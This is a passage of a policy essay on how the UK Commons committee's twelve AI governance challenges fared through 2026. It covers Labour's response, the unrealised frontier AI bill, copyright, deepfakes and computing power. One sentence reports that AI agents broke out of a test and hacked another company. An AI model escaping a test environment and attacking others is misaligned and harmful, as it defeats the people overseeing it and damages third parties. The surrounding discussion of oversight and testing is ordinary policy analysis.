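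The data bank, with its anonymised BBC data, raises a similar problem. The committee asked for "appropriate safeguards" without specifying them. Removing names protects the people the data describes but does not resolve copyright questions. If the bank held programmes, writers and musicians might own rights in them, and the committee did not say whether they would be paid.

In 2023 the committee wrote that "competing incentives" defined the copyright challenge, after hearing from a music industry body that wanted developers to ask permission and a libraries' group that thought stricter rules would hold back research. In 2024 it asked for a framework that acknowledged "the inevitable trade-offs". But it discussed these trade-offs only under copyright and did not connect them with its plans for wider access to data. Hawes and Hall, following the list, also dealt with copyright and data access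 separately.

The committee gave no rule for cases where two challenges conflict, which is a stronger objection to the list than the lack of a ranking. A minister who knew that copyright mattered more than access to data would still not know what to charge a start-up. One possible rule is that fees rise with a developer's revenue.

The government had not provided one either. In May 2024, Baroness Stowell, chair of the House of Lords Communications Committee, accused ministers of "avoiding taking sides on a contentious topic" (*Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*). Clark's committee did take a side on whether developers should pay, but left open how to keep data affordable for smaller ones. The wider dispute was still going in March 2026, when the trade body techUK (2026) rejected a new Lords report's recommendations on copyright and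 asked for more clarity on how to encourage text and data mining, so that Britain could attract AI investment.

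## What remained of the list after the 2024 election

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which Clark chaired, published its final report two days before Parliament dissolved. A chair can normally press ministers about a report for months, but Clark stood down at the July 2024 election. The committee knew that a different government might have to reply, so it addressed its conclusions to whoever took office.

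Labour won, and its ministers replied to the report on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after it came out. By then Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, chaired the committee. Neither she nor the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had helped write the recommendations. There was more continuity among officials. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024) records that Sarah Munby, who had defended the informal gap analysis to Clark a year earlier, sat beside Kyle when Onwurah's committee questioned him about his department in December 2024.

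### Labour's reply

Ministers responded to all 62 recommendations, according to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon. Under their plan, companies developing the most powerful models would face new legal requirements, while existing regulators would handle most other uses of AI because they knew their own fields best. Financial regulators, for example, would continue to oversee a bank's lending software.

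This was fairly close to the committee's division between present harms and existential risk. But Labour planned to legislate on frontier models, while the committee had been more concerned about whether ordinary regulators had enough power.

Ministers were least forthcoming when the committee asked them to publish information. The committee wanted to see the regulatory gap analysis. Whittaker records that ministers mentioned more funding and support for regulators in reply, but did not promise to publish the analysis. The committee also asked which models the AI Safety Institute had been unable to test, and why. Ministers said many details of the institute's work with developers were commercially sensitive. When the committee asked for a full list of the AI pilots that a government technical team was running, ministers said the team had incubated about 50 projects, not all of which were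 on its website.

Ministers had more progress to report on the public register of government algorithms. Clark had complained in 2023 that it held only six reports. By January 2025 the register was mandatory for central departments and about 85 other public bodies, and officials were implementing the requirement. The committee had wanted it to cover every public body, but they still only recommended it to the rest of the public sector.

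The committee came close to asking the new government to use the list as a plan when it recommended the "swift establishment of a domestic framework" that dealt with the challenges in its interim report. According to Whittaker's summary, ministers responded to the passage containing this request with promises about international partners and technical standards. On the individual challenges, they mostly described work already under way. Wiggin's *Governance of AI* mentions Ofcom's work on misinformation and the competition regulator's powers over digital markets, and Wright Hassall's *Recent UK developments on AI regulations and governance* adds digital skills in the school curriculum. The Conservatives had responded to the interim report in much the same way.

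### Did ministers agree with the committee about a law?

Some lawyers reported that the government had agreed with the committee that Britain needed a law specifically for AI (A&O Shearman, *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025; SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025).

The final report had not gone that far. Wiggin quotes the committee as telling the next government to "stand ready to introduce new AI-specific legislation" if the existing approach proved insufficient. Wright Hassall read this as advice to check first whether current law and developers' voluntary commitments were enough. A government that kept checking could follow that advice for years without passing new AI legislation.

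Wiggin instead says that ministers *welcomed* the committee's findings on the need to legislate for AI safety. This is weaker than saying they agreed, but it still credits the committee with finding a need for legislation. Three separate summaries describe the reply this way, so the overstatement probably began with the government rather than the lawyers.

Ministers had some excuse for this, because the committee had asked for a bill in 2023, but that bill was to be about existing regulators. Labour instead promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems".

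The committee did not persuade Labour to promise these rules either. The party had made the pledge in its manifesto and repeated it in the King's Speech of July 2024, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Conservatives had made a case for similar rules in February 2024, before the committee's final report came out. The January 2025 reply therefore shows that ministers found the committee useful to cite, but not that the committee changed their minds.

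### The bill that never arrived

In November 2024 a minister told the Lords that the new law would strengthen the AI Safety Institute and build on the voluntary commitments companies had made at Bletchley and Seoul, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). In its January reply, the government promised a consultation "shortly", and Whittaker expected it in spring 2025 because another government document that month had given that date.

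A year into the Labour government, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported that ministers had published neither an AI bill nor a consultation. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill either, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted. Ministers instead proposed a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test new products under temporarily relaxed rules.

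AI became a more urgent subject that summer, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked another company. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), but he did not announce a frontier AI bill in that passage. Days earlier, Breese had reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

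At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham set out four principles for AI. He said humans must keep control of AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must be used for good. He meant the principles to start an international conversation during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

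Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require the independent testing the prime minister wanted. He told the BBC that British rules adopted alone could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same interview.

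Reynolds has a point, because a company in California could release its next model in Britain late, or not at all, if British law added months of testing. But many developers already accept tests. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a minister told the Lords that the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) had tested more than 30 frontier models by January 2026. A legal duty would add little work for a company that already cooperates. It would matter most when a company refused testing, which voluntary agreements can't compel.

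The government has also sought some powers over AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 19 October it tabled an amendment that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. If she is right, the bill could give ministers some of the powers that Reynolds thought unwise in an AI law.

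By the end of 2026 the prime minister was seeking "global guardrails" and warning about losing control of AI. This position is much closer to the committee's 2023 call for international rules than to the doubts about a global regime in its 2024 revision.

### Citations and shared subjects

In nearly all of the later record, committees and ministers discuss some of the same problems without citing the list.

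The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, came closest to citing the list. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) named the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee among several committees that had done "important work" on related matters. The summary and introduction covered at least five of the twelve challenges (bias, privacy, black boxes, deepfakes and liability) but did not mention the list itself.

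It arranged these problems by the rights they threaten, such as equality, privacy and a remedy for people who are harmed. It also called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, whereas Clark's committee had been content to start with existing regulators. Both inquiries heard from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Clark's committee questioned him about privacy, and he sat on the human rights committee's first panel, according to UK Parliament. Hearing from the same experts is a simpler explanation for the two inquiries' shared concerns than borrowing from the list.

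By the autumn of 2026 the science department had become part of a larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The committee that scrutinises the new department, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, published its own list on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) identifies ten gaps in how Britain governs AI safety. For example, there is no legal right to examine a model, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release.

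The twelve challenges do not appear in the report's summary, and the ten gaps have little in common with them beyond liability and the release of open models. Bias, copyright, jobs and computing power are missing from the newer list, partly because Byrne's committee examined frontier AI, while Clark's tried to cover the whole field. But it is easier to hold ministers to the newer list. Anyone can check whether Parliament has created a duty to report incidents, whereas it is much harder to say when the government has dealt with "bias".

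Rough's briefing for MPs also covers bias and opaque systems. Her published summary traces government policy through Labour's manifesto, the safety summits and the AI Security Institute without mentioning Clark's committee or its list.

Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee kept working on related subjects. According to its publications record, it published the government's response to its report on social media and misinformation in October 2025. It reported on technology sovereignty in 2026. Misinformation overlaps with the misrepresentation challenge, and a country's dependence on foreign technology can affect its access to compute, but neither topic shows that the committee was working from Clark's list.

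The same caution applies to debates. In the Commons in December 2025, the MP Iqbal Mohamed argued that regulators could audit services provided by people but lacked ways to enforce the rules on AI tools (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Clark had pressed ministers on a similar question. In the Lords in June 2026, Lord McNally contrasted the technology industry's hopes for productivity with warnings from the creative industries, the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Pope (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said he had heard these views in briefings and hearings of the Lords committee on which he sat. Someone may have mentioned the twelve challenges in passing during these long debates, but that would be weak evidence of influence unless the speaker had taken an argument or a proposal from them.

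### Copyright, deepfakes, computing power and frontier models

Any lasting effect of the list should be visible in particular policies. Copyright is a good place to look because the committee proposed a specific measure, a licensing scheme. Britain had no such scheme in prospect when ministers set out their programme in the King's Speech in May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no plans in the speech for legislation on AI and copyright and described the debate as continuing. Ministers therefore had no new copyright policy to credit to the committee.

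The law has moved further on misrepresentation. The Conservatives' deepfake bill fell at the election, but Narayan said in his October speech that he had since banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also lets ministers make more rules about illegal AI-generated content, though they had not used that power when Rough wrote in October.

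The committee had wanted action against such images, so the ban meets part of its challenge. But it covers only intimate images, so it does not apply to a faked recording of a candidate's speech. When Narayan described the ban, he presented it as his own achievement and spoke of standing up to "the richest man in the world", but did not mention the committee.

The government has done roughly what Clark's committee hoped on computing power. The committee had asked for a larger national AI Research Resource, a set of supercomputers for researchers. In January 2025 ministers promised to expand publicly controlled computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) reports that they also began work on a facility to double the research resource's capacity.

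However, ministers made the promise in response to Matt Clifford, Sunak's former summit representative, rather than the committee. They had commissioned a plan from him, and they accepted its recommendation for more computing power on 13 January, three days after they answered the committee. Because the committee had also recommended more computing power, it is unclear from the timing which of them had more influence, but the government publicly credited Clifford. A target for capacity also does not settle who gets to use it, which was the committee's original concern.

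Frontier models were the only issue on which ministers said the committee had supported their policy, and they overstated what it had asked for. They then failed to pass the law, and in November 2026 Byrne's committee wrote that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

### Clark after Parliament

Since leaving the Commons, Clark, a former business secretary, has worked mostly on innovation and industry. He took a role at the Warwick Innovation District, which the University of Warwick set up to connect its research with business, and joined the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, which advises the government. He has also given evidence to parliamentary committees. He could use these positions to revive the list, but he does not appear to have done so.

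A sitting chair has the advantage of being able to question the prime minister in person. Byrne did so twelve days after his committee's report came out, and told Burnham that the four principles echoed it. Burnham still gave other sources for them, including the AI Security Institute, fellow leaders and the AI companies. He did credit one Conservative, Rishi Sunak, with setting up the institute.
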